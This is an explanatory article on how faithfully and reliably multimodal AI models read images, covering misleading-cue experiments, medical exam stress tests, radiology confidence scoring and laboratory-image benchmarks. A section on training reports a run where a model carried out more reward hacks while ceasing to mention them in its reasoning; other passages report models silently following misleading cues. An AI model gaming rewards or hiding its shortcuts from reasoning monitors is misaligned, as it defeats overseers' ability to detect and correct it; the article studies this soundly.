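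A model's written steps sometimes contradict its conclusion. In one example, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so they are a reason to check the answer. They were less common with visual cues, which models also mention least.

### Models can mention a cue and still follow it

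A model that mentions a misleading cue is not necessarily more likely to resist it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested this with 50 pictures of coloured polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without a cue. When marks in the picture favoured a wrong option, the model chose that option on 44 pictures and did not mention the marks on 40 of those. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong option, the model chose it on 49 pictures and mentioned at least one of the cues on all but six.

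The model would seem to have improved greatly if we counted only the explanations that mentioned neither the written hint nor the marks in the picture, but it made five more mistakes. Of the 49 explanations that came with wrong answers, 35 were incomplete because they mentioned the hint but not the marks.

Asking for evidence did not stop the model from following cues. When prompted to give its visual evidence first and mention any cues, the model still got 39 of a matched set of 40 polygon pictures wrong, although it mentioned a cue in every wrong answer. On photos with recoloured objects, the same prompt raised the share of answers that followed the cue from 83% to 95%.

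Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on newer commercial models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly without cues.

| Model | Questions | Followed the misleading cues | Followed them without mentioning either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Recoloured photos | 0 of 48 | 0 |
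| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Recoloured photos | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

The tests are too small and their settings too different to rank the models, and none of the three is its developer's strongest. The tests do show that the problem persists in models from late 2026 and depends heavily on the question. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never followed the cues on recoloured photos but nearly always did on questions about art style and similarity, perhaps because those are harder to settle by looking. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *SPD-Faith Bench*, where older commercial models such as GPT-4o became highly susceptible to a question's wording when the visual evidence was too weak to confirm an answer.

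### Whether the steps mention what mattered in the picture

Faithful steps should also mention the parts of the picture that affected the answer. Menzat and colleagues tested this by erasing one object, such as a backpack, from each of several thousand photos. To measure the effect, they added up the sizes of the changes in the possible answers' probabilities and halved the total. If four options go from 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% to 50%, 40%, 5% and 5%, the shift is 30 percentage points. Faithful steps should mention the object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

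Across eight open models with thinking mode off, the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the steps mentioned the object averaged 0.20 on one set of questions and 0.13 on the other. A correlation of 0 means no relationship. The correlation was higher for explanations the models wrote after answering, at 0.30 and 0.26.

Part of that difference may come from the test. The researchers also ran photos through the editing software without removing anything. With step-by-step reasoning, one model's probabilities shifted by an average of 7.9 points, compared with 13.8 when the software removed an object. More than half of the shift may therefore have been noise unrelated to the object. When the model answered first, the figures were 3.5 and 9.6 points, so about a third of the shift was noise. More noise would weaken the correlation for step-by-step reasoning even if the steps were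 as faithful as the explanations given after an answer.

A detailed visual description also does not prove that a model used the picture, because Asadi and colleagues recorded mirages, in which models described images they had never received.

### When training discourages models from mentioning shortcuts

Training can make written steps less informative. In reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes earn a high score through a shortcut, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) analyses a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was separate from any released model.

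Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

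If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, but someone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Users usually cannot tell whether a developer has applied such a penalty, deliberately or by accident.

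### Steps that a model cannot do without

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments make written steps look less useful than they are, because they do not distinguish unfaithful steps from incomplete ones. A person who recognizes a colleague cannot list every feature that helped, but that does not make "I recognized her face" false. On questions that require several linked facts, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including over half of them in some models.

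This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a failure, but some of the visual cases are still failures. In one of Rahimiakbar's examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified a polygon as purple, but after a misleading hint it gave an incomplete and false explanation, in which it called the same polygon red.

By contrast, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, not as a full account of how the model reached its answer (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). If a model cannot do a long calculation without writing it down, the text has to contain much of the work.

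*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this idea on eleven models with hints that they had to decode, such as an arithmetic expression whose result identified an answer option. When a model could not work out the result without writing, using the hint left traces in the text. Models differed in which hints required this. Most needed written work to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 needed it only partly and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly at all. The models also tended to write out their reasoning when they did not need to, unless told to hide it.

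The argument applies better to calculation than to perception, because models can do much of their visual processing without writing anything, as Qwen3-VL-32B did with overlapping shapes. If a model adds up a column of scanned numbers, its written steps may show how it did the sum, but not why it read a faint 3 as an 8.

### What an analyst can infer from a good explanation

A convincing explanation supports an answer only if the model writes such explanations more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and gives convincing explanations for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to only about 82%.

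An analyst can learn much more by checking the explanation against the image. If the claims and the logic hold up for 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones, passing the check raises the chance that the answer is right to 95%. These percentages are invented, but Zhang's study of small open models suggests that such checks can catch many errors. When written steps had turned a right answer into a wrong one, 57% of the explanations misstated the shapes' positions, and another 24% drew the wrong conclusion from a true statement about them.

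Asking the model to review its own steps is a less selective check. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for illogical steps in its own solutions to 69 problems. It flagged all 13 solutions that people had confirmed were illogical, but also 40 of the other 56.

Even a thorough check of the steps can miss that the email determined the answer if the model described the chart accurately. To detect this, the analyst has to change the email and keep the chart the same. If, over repeated runs, the model gives one year when the email names 2024 and another when it names 2022, the email is influencing the answer. A model's stated rule also does not reliably predict how it will judge the next picture, since *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) found that multimodal models, unlike people, did not follow the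 rules they had given for their own colour judgements.

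## Medical images: high scores and stress tests

Doctors found mistakes in a model's explanations for many of the medical image questions it answered correctly. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each question has one or more images, such as a photo of a rash or a CT scan, and five answer options.

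GPT-4V got 81.6% right. Nine physicians, each answering only the questions in their own specialty, got 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. The gap between GPT-4V and the physicians working from memory could be due to chance.

GPT-4V also had to describe the picture, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason its way to an answer. The physicians compared each part with the journal's official explanation. In 60 of GPT-4V's 169 right answers (35.5%), at least one part was flawed. The description of the picture was flawed in 27.2% of the right answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognize that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause.

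These rates are rough because only one physician graded each explanation, and when others regraded 34 of them, they agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. Nobody graded the physicians' own explanations, so the study cannot show whether physicians make fewer such mistakes.

GPT-4V also correctly answered 36 (78%) of the 46 questions that the physicians missed when answering from memory. This is close to its score on the whole set, so its errors were largely independent of theirs. A doctor and a model could therefore do better together than either alone, if the doctor can tell when the model is right.

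### Removing the picture

In 2025 a Microsoft-led team posted stress tests that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. The team changed exam questions in ways that should predictably affect a model that relies on the picture. The main models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o.

The first test removed the pictures from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal. The second did the same for a smaller set of NEJM questions that the team chose because they cannot be answered properly without the picture. Random guessing would get 20% of that set right.

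| Model | JAMA, with → without pictures | NEJM, with → without | NEJM questions that need the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

GPT-4o's 3.4% is the lowest score in the table but reflects the best behaviour. When the picture was missing, GPT-4o usually declined to answer, while the other models kept naming diagnoses. After the same correction for lucky guesses used for MMMU-Pro, GPT-5 scores about 22% without the pictures and 58% with them. The pictures therefore account for most, but far from all, of its score on these questions.

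Other exams give similar results. In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, GPT-4V answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and adding the images did not help. On a Japanese radiology board exam, o3 scored 67% without images and 72% with them, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*.

To find out what the benchmarks measure, the Microsoft-led team had three clinicians rate each benchmark on ten scales, such as how many steps of inference it requires and how closely someone must examine the image. The ratings help explain why removing the images made so little difference to scores on the JAMA benchmark.

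| Benchmark | Reasoning needed | Dependence on the image | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | Low | Low | 87.4% |
| JAMA | High | Low, mostly solvable from text | 86.6% |
| NEJM | High | High | 80.9% |
| VQA-RAD | Low | High | 67.9% |
| PMC-VQA | Low | High | 58.9% |

GPT-5 scored highest on the two benchmarks that depend least on the image, and lowest on two that depend on it heavily but need little reasoning. The benchmarks also differ in their question formats and the quality of their answer keys, so this pattern is only suggestive.

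### Changing the options

The third test shuffled the answer options on the questions that need their pictures. Without the pictures, shuffling lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3's by a similar amount, but did not change o4-mini's. The team interprets the drops as a sign that models rely on the position of the answer. But with the pictures, shuffling raised GPT-5's score by almost five points. A new order does not make a picture easier to read, so changes of this size may be mostly chance.

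The fourth test gives much clearer results. The team replaced one to four of the wrong options with other plausible diagnoses and left the right answer in place.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without pictures | GPT-5 with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance, so its advantage had come from the original answer options. It might have memorized these public quiz questions or learned which diagnosis in a familiar group is usually the answer.

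With pictures, GPT-5's score rose to 90.9%. Since the text no longer helped, the model must have been using the pictures. The new wrong options were presumably easier to rule out by looking at the pictures than the journal's, which may have been chosen to resemble the right answer. GPT-5 could thus score 66% or 91% on the same pictures depending on the wrong options, whereas a patient's scan doesn't come with answer options.

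In another version, the team replaced one wrong option with "unknown". That would be the sensible choice without the picture, but GPT-5 chose the original diagnosis 42.9% of the time, slightly more often than before.

### Swapping the picture

For the fifth test, the team kept the question and options but replaced the picture with one showing a different disease from the options, so the right answer changed. In one diagnosis question, the original picture shows dermatomyositis, a disease of the skin and muscles. The other options include carcinoid syndrome, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria.

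| Picture | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatomyositis (original) | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis |
| None | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Endocarditis |
| Endocarditis | Endocarditis | Endocarditis | Endocarditis |
| Lichen planus | Lichen planus | Dermatomyositis | Lichen planus |
| Porphyria | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis | Dermatomyositis |

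GPT-5 followed the new picture twice but returned to the original answer, dermatomyositis, for porphyria. If it had only been repeating a memorized answer, it would have said dermatomyositis every time. The results fit a model that uses the picture when it recognizes the signs and otherwise relies on prior expectations.

Across all the swapped questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The team concludes that the models had relied on learned links between questions and answers. That probably explains part of the drop, but the new pictures may also have been harder. The journal had picked the original pictures for a quiz, while the team found the replacements through Google's image search and checked that they matched their labels. No doctors took the swapped version, so there is no human score to help show whether it was harder.

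Another example suggests that the substituted pictures were harder. The original answer was Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal. When the team substituted a picture of a brain aneurysm, all five models answered Paget disease, which was neither the old answer nor the new one. Counting how many wrong answers matched the original diagnosis would help separate the two causes.

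Finally, the team read the models' explanations. Some supported a right answer with features that were not in the picture. When a model misread a picture at the start, its later reasoning often relied on the mistake. The team gives examples but does not report how often these errors occurred.

### Harder cases and newer models

The models were old by the time the journal published the tests. GPT-5 was ten months old, and Google had already replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Asadi and colleagues, whose text-only model beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions, found the same pattern when they removed the images from tests of two somewhat newer models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

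The closest newer evidence on swapped pictures is Zhang's test with overlapping shapes, in which GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon usually based their answers on the new picture. This suggests that the best models of late 2026 will abandon an earlier answer when they can tell it is wrong. The test doesn't show whether they can tell when the picture is of a rash or a scan.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tests that more directly, because it has no answer options to exploit. Its first version has 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI images, each with one clear diagnosis. Each answer had to name the diagnosis, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. Four radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

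Two months later, the team's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported a large improvement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% in Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. The model diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a folded bowel, and correctly described where the appendix was.

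The claim in that title is less certain than the improvement. The original paper's breakdowns by type of scan and by part of the body both imply that trainees averaged about 55%, not 45%. If so, Gemini 3 Pro was roughly level with them. Either way, it scored far below the radiologists. The cases were picked for their difficulty, so these results provide little evidence about performance on routine ones.

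Finding an abnormality can be harder for models than handling it once found. In *ABRA* (2026), models operate the kind of software that radiologists use to view scans. In one version of the test, they receive the correct findings and only have to enter them. In the other, they must read the images themselves.

| Model | Marking findings: given → from images | Grading breast scans: given → from images |
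|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 2% | 100% → 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% → 3% | 100% → 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% → 25% | 100% → 18% |

The models could operate the software, so most of the loss came from reading the images. None of the three was its developer's strongest model by late 2026.

Training a model specifically for medicine helps with some tasks. In the Microsoft-led study, the specialist model MedVERSA scored 0.273 for how closely the findings in its chest X-ray reports matched those in radiologists' reports, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 scored 0.140, slightly worse than GPT-4o, even though it was 14 points ahead of GPT-4o on the NEJM questions.

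### Knowing when not to answer

The second version of RadLE has 200 cases and also measures whether models recognize when they are uncertain. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models, including several from 2026. Each model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

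Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap in accuracy alone was much smaller, and Gemini 3 Pro was almost as accurate as the radiologists. Many models lost points for confident wrong diagnoses. Models built for medicine were among the worst because they attempted nearly every case.

The maximum score is 2,000 points for 200 cases, or ten points per case. Suppose a model answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right. It gains 1,200 points and loses 800, finishing with 400. If it had answered "I don't know" on half of its 80 mistakes, it would have scored 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses, which is more than any model in the test scored.

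*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better systems do not automatically become safer in this respect. The researchers gave 34 open models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could seriously harm a patient if someone acted on them. The models answered 73.5% of the questions correctly on average, and nearly half of their wrong answers were options the radiologist had marked.

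The researchers measured confidence by asking the model each question repeatedly and checking how often it gave the same answer. Confidence averaged 94.9 out of 100 for right answers and 87.8 for high-risk wrong ones. Getting the same diagnosis several times is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

The models could also search Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. Replacing a single search with a multi-step one raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but confident, dangerous errors rose from 5.7% to 8.0% of all answers. On 200 questions, that is about four more right answers and five more dangerous errors per model. Notes written by clinicians who knew the answers raised accuracy to 94.1% and cut these errors to 1.6%.

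Wind and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be more confident when wrong, but were also wrong less often. They leave open whether the same holds for images. Yesil (2026), in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology*, summarizes the study as evidence that larger models raise the risk of confident errors, but it does not establish that. The models it tested differ in training and design as well as size, and Wind and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

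### Do models help doctors read images?

An exam score measures how often a model answers correctly under exam conditions, and a stress test measures how much that score depends on the image. Only a study of doctors using a model can show whether it helps them make better diagnoses, and in some of these studies the model worked from a person's description instead of the image.

One such study appeared in *Radiology* in May 2026. People reading brain MRI scans wrote down what they saw, and a language model used their notes to suggest diagnoses. RT Medical (2026), a vendor of imaging software, says the readers were neurology and neurosurgery residents, radiology residents and senior neuroradiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports that the least experienced readers gained the most and the neuroradiologists gained little. But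 the model's suggestions were more accurate when an experienced reader had written the notes, so the readers who gained the most were also giving it the poorest information.

A study from Seoul shows how much a model can depend on such notes. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that expert-written descriptions of chest images raised a model's accuracy from 27% to 76%. Ten readers interpreted images from 100 patients, first alone and then with a model's advice. RT Medical adds that the researchers randomly assigned either a more accurate or a less accurate model, and that the more accurate one was right 76% of the time. The matching 76% figures suggest that this model had the experts' descriptions. If so, its advice depended on an expert having already read the image.

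Well-argued explanations led readers to accept right advice, but also wrong advice. More expert readers were less likely to accept the wrong advice.

ReachMD's *Examining LLM Assistance in Brain Tumor MRI Interpretation* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes a study of 127 confirmed brain tumours in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received MRI images, and reports that trainees made better diagnoses after seeing the models' suggestions. The study had only three trainees, and they were looking at each case for the second time, which might have improved their diagnoses by itself. Each case was also a single slide of selected images, so nobody had to find the relevant images in a full scan, which is part of a radiologist's work.

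The format of a model's advice can also affect physicians' accuracy. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of presenting a model's explanation to physicians. Step-by-step explanations led to the most accurate diagnoses, while lists of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step explanations may help because they contain claims a radiologist can check against the image.

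This evidence is separate from evidence about narrow imaging software, which does one job, such as marking suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. Regulators approve such software for a specific use, and its results are weak evidence of how a general chatbot would read the same images. Regular use of narrow software may also make doctors worse at working without it, an effect that exam scores don't measure. The Decoder describes a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop.

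## Scientific images and professional files: how often a model is right every time

*VIALS-AA* tests how consistently models read laboratory images by asking every question three times and giving credit only when all three answers are right. Artificial Analysis reported the first results in November (*VIALS-AA*, 2026).

### Reading laboratory images

The 161 questions come from *VIALS*, by Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) at the company Handshake AI. Its 31 contributors, most of whom have doctoral training and more than six years in the life-science industry, wrote questions about the images they use at work. These include microscope pictures of cells, photos of gels that separate proteins, and maps of plasmids (small rings of DNA). The answers are short and open-ended, not multiple-choice.

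A second expert, and often a third, answered each question without seeing the first expert's answer. Lau and colleagues kept a question only if the experts agreed, either at once or after discussion. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes images that specialists interpret differently, and a working laboratory cannot discard those. The experts took 16 minutes per question on average, including time to write a justification. The study has no human baseline because it does not report how often people working alone got the questions right.

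Without tools, the best models averaged 26.5% accuracy, and none got more than 17% of the questions right on all three runs. Most models did much better when they could use code to crop, enlarge and measure the images. The table shows average accuracy for five models that used the same agent software.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Cost per attempt with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | $0.92 |
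| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 40.4% | $0.16 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | $0.01 |

A model's score also depends on the agent program it runs in. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.1% in Codex, OpenAI's own program, almost nine points more than in the program used for the table.

Lau and colleagues argue that a competent model shouldn't need tools, because scientists can answer such questions fairly quickly just by looking. At least one of their questions makes this doubtful. It asks the model to rank samples by how much of a certain protein they contain, which shows up as the darkness of a band. The answer key puts sample 3 above sample 1 because software measured a 5% difference. Four of the ten models called it a tie, and a person judging by eye might well do the same.

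The study attributes 83% to 93% of each model's failures to misreading the image, most often by miscounting. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly ignored cells that touched the edge of the picture but counted only five of the remaining six. Another task was to identify which features on a plasmid map were at least 600 units long. GLM-4.6V named one because it is "typically" that long, without measuring it.

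These percentages are less solid than the accuracy scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the failures without seeing the images, using only the question, the right answer and the model's written reasoning. Its instructions also defined a counting error as not knowing which objects count under the rules of the experiment, which is a failure of knowledge rather than perception. LamaLab and M3RG, two research groups that run a benchmark of scientific work called MaCBench, describe the opposite pattern on it, with models perceiving better than they reason and doing worse as tasks need more steps.

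### Right once or right every time

Suppose two models each answer four questions three times. These runs are invented.

| Question | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right, right | right, right, right |
| 2 | right, right, right | right, wrong, right |
| 3 | right, right, right | wrong, right, wrong |
| 4 | wrong, wrong, wrong | wrong, wrong, wrong |
| **Average accuracy** | 75% | 50% |
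| **Right at least once** | 75% | 75% |
| **Right all three times** | 75% | 25% |

Both models can solve three of the four questions. Someone who checks every answer might be happy with either, since model Y will eventually give a correct one, but model X would be much better for acting on the answer from a single run.

In *VIALS-AA*, every model could run code and inspect the images. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, answering 103 of the 161 questions (64%) correctly on all three runs, and GPT-6 Astra answered 101. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so the two are effectively tied. Google had released Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so a laboratory might not have been able to use it.

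The 64% is also more impressive than it looks beside Claude Opus 5's 65.8% in the earlier study. The 65.8% is an average over runs, and a model's score for being right every time can't be higher than its average.

The difference between the two measures is clearest for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once in three runs, but Astra solved 63% on all three and Kimi only 45%. Astra was right on some runs and wrong on others for roughly 12% of the questions, compared with 30% for Kimi. Of the questions each model solved at least once, Astra solved about 84% every time and Kimi about 60%.

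The scores also show where the errors are. If a model has the same chance p of answering every question correctly on any run, it will be right

- all three times on p³ of the questions, and
- at least once on 1 − (1 − p)³ of them.

If Kimi had the same chance of answering every question correctly on each run, that chance would have to be about 77% for it to be right every time on 45% of the questions. It would then have solved nearly 99% of the questions at least once, but it solved only three-quarters. The questions must differ greatly in difficulty, and both models failed about a quarter of them on every run.

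Asking a model the same question again is only a partial check on its answer. If the answers differ, the user knows that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because a model can make the same mistake three times, as Wind and colleagues found with dangerous errors in radiology. *VIALS-AA* counts right answers, so it does not show how often the wrong ones agreed.

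Asking models how sure they were helped only a little in identifying correct answers in the original study, where models worked without tools. For seven models, high-confidence answers were 6 to 20 points more accurate than the rest. But no model was right on more than 30% of its high-confidence answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash expressed high confidence in over 96% of its responses.

### A short inspection that worked and a long one that failed

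One *VIALS-AA* question shows a gel on which proteins appear as spots. The vertical axis gives their mass in kilodaltons (kDa), and numbered arrows point to individual spots. The model must estimate the mass range of spot 22. The right answer is 40–50 kDa.

GPT-6 Astra checked the size of the picture, which was only 412 by 409 pixels, and opened it. It then made a copy four times as large, looked at that, and gave the right answer without measuring anything or drawing reference lines. This took six turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and gets a result.

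Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times. It laid grids over the picture, adjusted thresholds and drew lines at known masses. In its last annotated picture, it circled the printed "22" and the tip of the arrow, and placed the tip on the line it had drawn at 50 kDa. It then answered 50–70 kDa.

A third model's measurements help explain the mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 enlarged the picture, measured the positions of the scale marks and calculated the mass at several points. It got about 53 kDa for the printed number, 49.7 for the tip of the arrow and 48.7 for the faint spot itself. The label is therefore in the range Grok chose, but the protein is just below it. Grok seems to have measured the annotation instead of the spot, an error that greater precision would not have corrected. Sonnet took 18 turns, and its result shows that careful measurement can also work when the model measures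 the spot itself.

These are single runs on one question, chosen by Artificial Analysis to illustrate different approaches. The overall scores show the same pattern. Sonnet 5.5 got 60% of the questions right every time and GPT-6.1 Sol got 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls. Grok 4.7 cost the most to run, at $1.77 per question, compared with $0.06 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Inspection can still help, since tools raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy from 24% to 66%. But the number of tokens a model uses is a poor guide to how much it gains from tools. In the original study, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about a million tokens per attempt and gained 14 points, while Kimi K3 used a little over half as many and gained 43.

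Even a single model can score lower at a higher effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at extra-high effort on GDP.pdf, a test Artificial Analysis uses to assess visual reasoning. A long record of checks therefore shouldn't reassure a reader much. Checking whether the model marked the right object in the last annotated image is more useful.

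### The same question asked in two ways

Repeating a question word for word tests only one kind of consistency. Users also phrase the same question differently, and *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' answers are still consistent when they do. Its benchmark, ConVBench, has 686 images, mostly everyday photos, each with two questions whose answers should agree.

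Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "no" when asked whether a street scene had more people on the sidewalk than cars on the road. When asked whether the number of people in the same scene was greater or less than the number of cars, it answered "greater."

ConVBench reports two scores on pairs of questions. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the model gets both questions right or both wrong. Robust accuracy is the share on which it gets both right. The last column below is a new calculation of the single-question accuracy these scores imply.

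| Model | Consistency | Both right | Single questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 71.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 70.8% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.2% | 59.1% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 62.1% | 4.4% | 23% |

GPT-4.1 would have scored about 83% on an ordinary benchmark with one question per picture. But on 23% of the pictures, it got one question right and the other wrong. If its two answers had been unrelated, it would have got both right about 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83), and the real figure was only slightly higher. So a right answer to one question made a right answer to the other only slightly more likely.

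DeepSeek-VL2-tiny looks fairly consistent only because it usually got both questions wrong.

Some of the apparent contradictions may not be real. In the paper's main example, one question is whether a batter has hit the ball, and the other is whether the ball is flying towards or away from him. The authors treat "yes" and "away" as equivalent, but a ball he missed would also be flying away once it had passed him. A multimodal model wrote most of the questions, with instructions to make the second question hard to answer from the first answer alone. People then checked every pair. Many pairs may therefore be closely related questions, not two versions of the same one, which would make the models look less consistent than they are.

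Training can reduce the problem. Jing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on similar pairs and rewarded it only when its two answers were consistent, with no separate reward for correct ones. The share of pairs where it got both answers right rose from 33.2% to 61.7%. Practice on the same style of question probably explains part of this gain, but the model's score on a different visual test also rose, from 64.4% to 75.5%.

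All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The method is still useful. For example, a user can ask a model for the largest value in a chart and then ask, in a new conversation, whether any value exceeds that number. Artificial Analysis runs a comparable check, AA-Symmetry, on newer models. It moves or rewords the options or negates the question, but it does not test images.

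### Drawings, schematics and scans

Professional work seldom ends with a short answer. On November 10, 2026, *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) announced a Google test in which models must produce finished files. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes the test's design and first results.

The benchmark has 200 tasks from ten industries. A model receives project files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans, and must produce a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or marked-up image. It has up to 250 turns, in which it can run code, search the web and view images. Unlike in many tests of office work, the model needs the visual files to do the task.

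Each task has about 70 criteria, which carry different weights. "Regression" criteria are basic checks that any capable model should pass, so a failure there would suggest that a new model had got worse at something. "Climb" criteria are harder and meant to separate strong models. The main score uses only the second kind:

score = total weight of the Climb criteria met ÷ total weight of all Climb criteria

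Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. Fable cost an average of $31.97 per task, compared with $6.29 for Carbon and $1.11 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored within ten points of Fable.

### Why 57% is not the share of usable files

In a hypothetical task, a model has to compare a building's floor plans with its list of doors and report any fire door that does not meet the required rating. The Climb criteria and weights in this example are invented.

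| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the one door with too low a rating | 3 | No |
| Gives the right location for every other fire door | 2 | Yes |
| Cites the drawing for each door | 1 | Yes |
| Marks each door on the plan | 1 | Yes |

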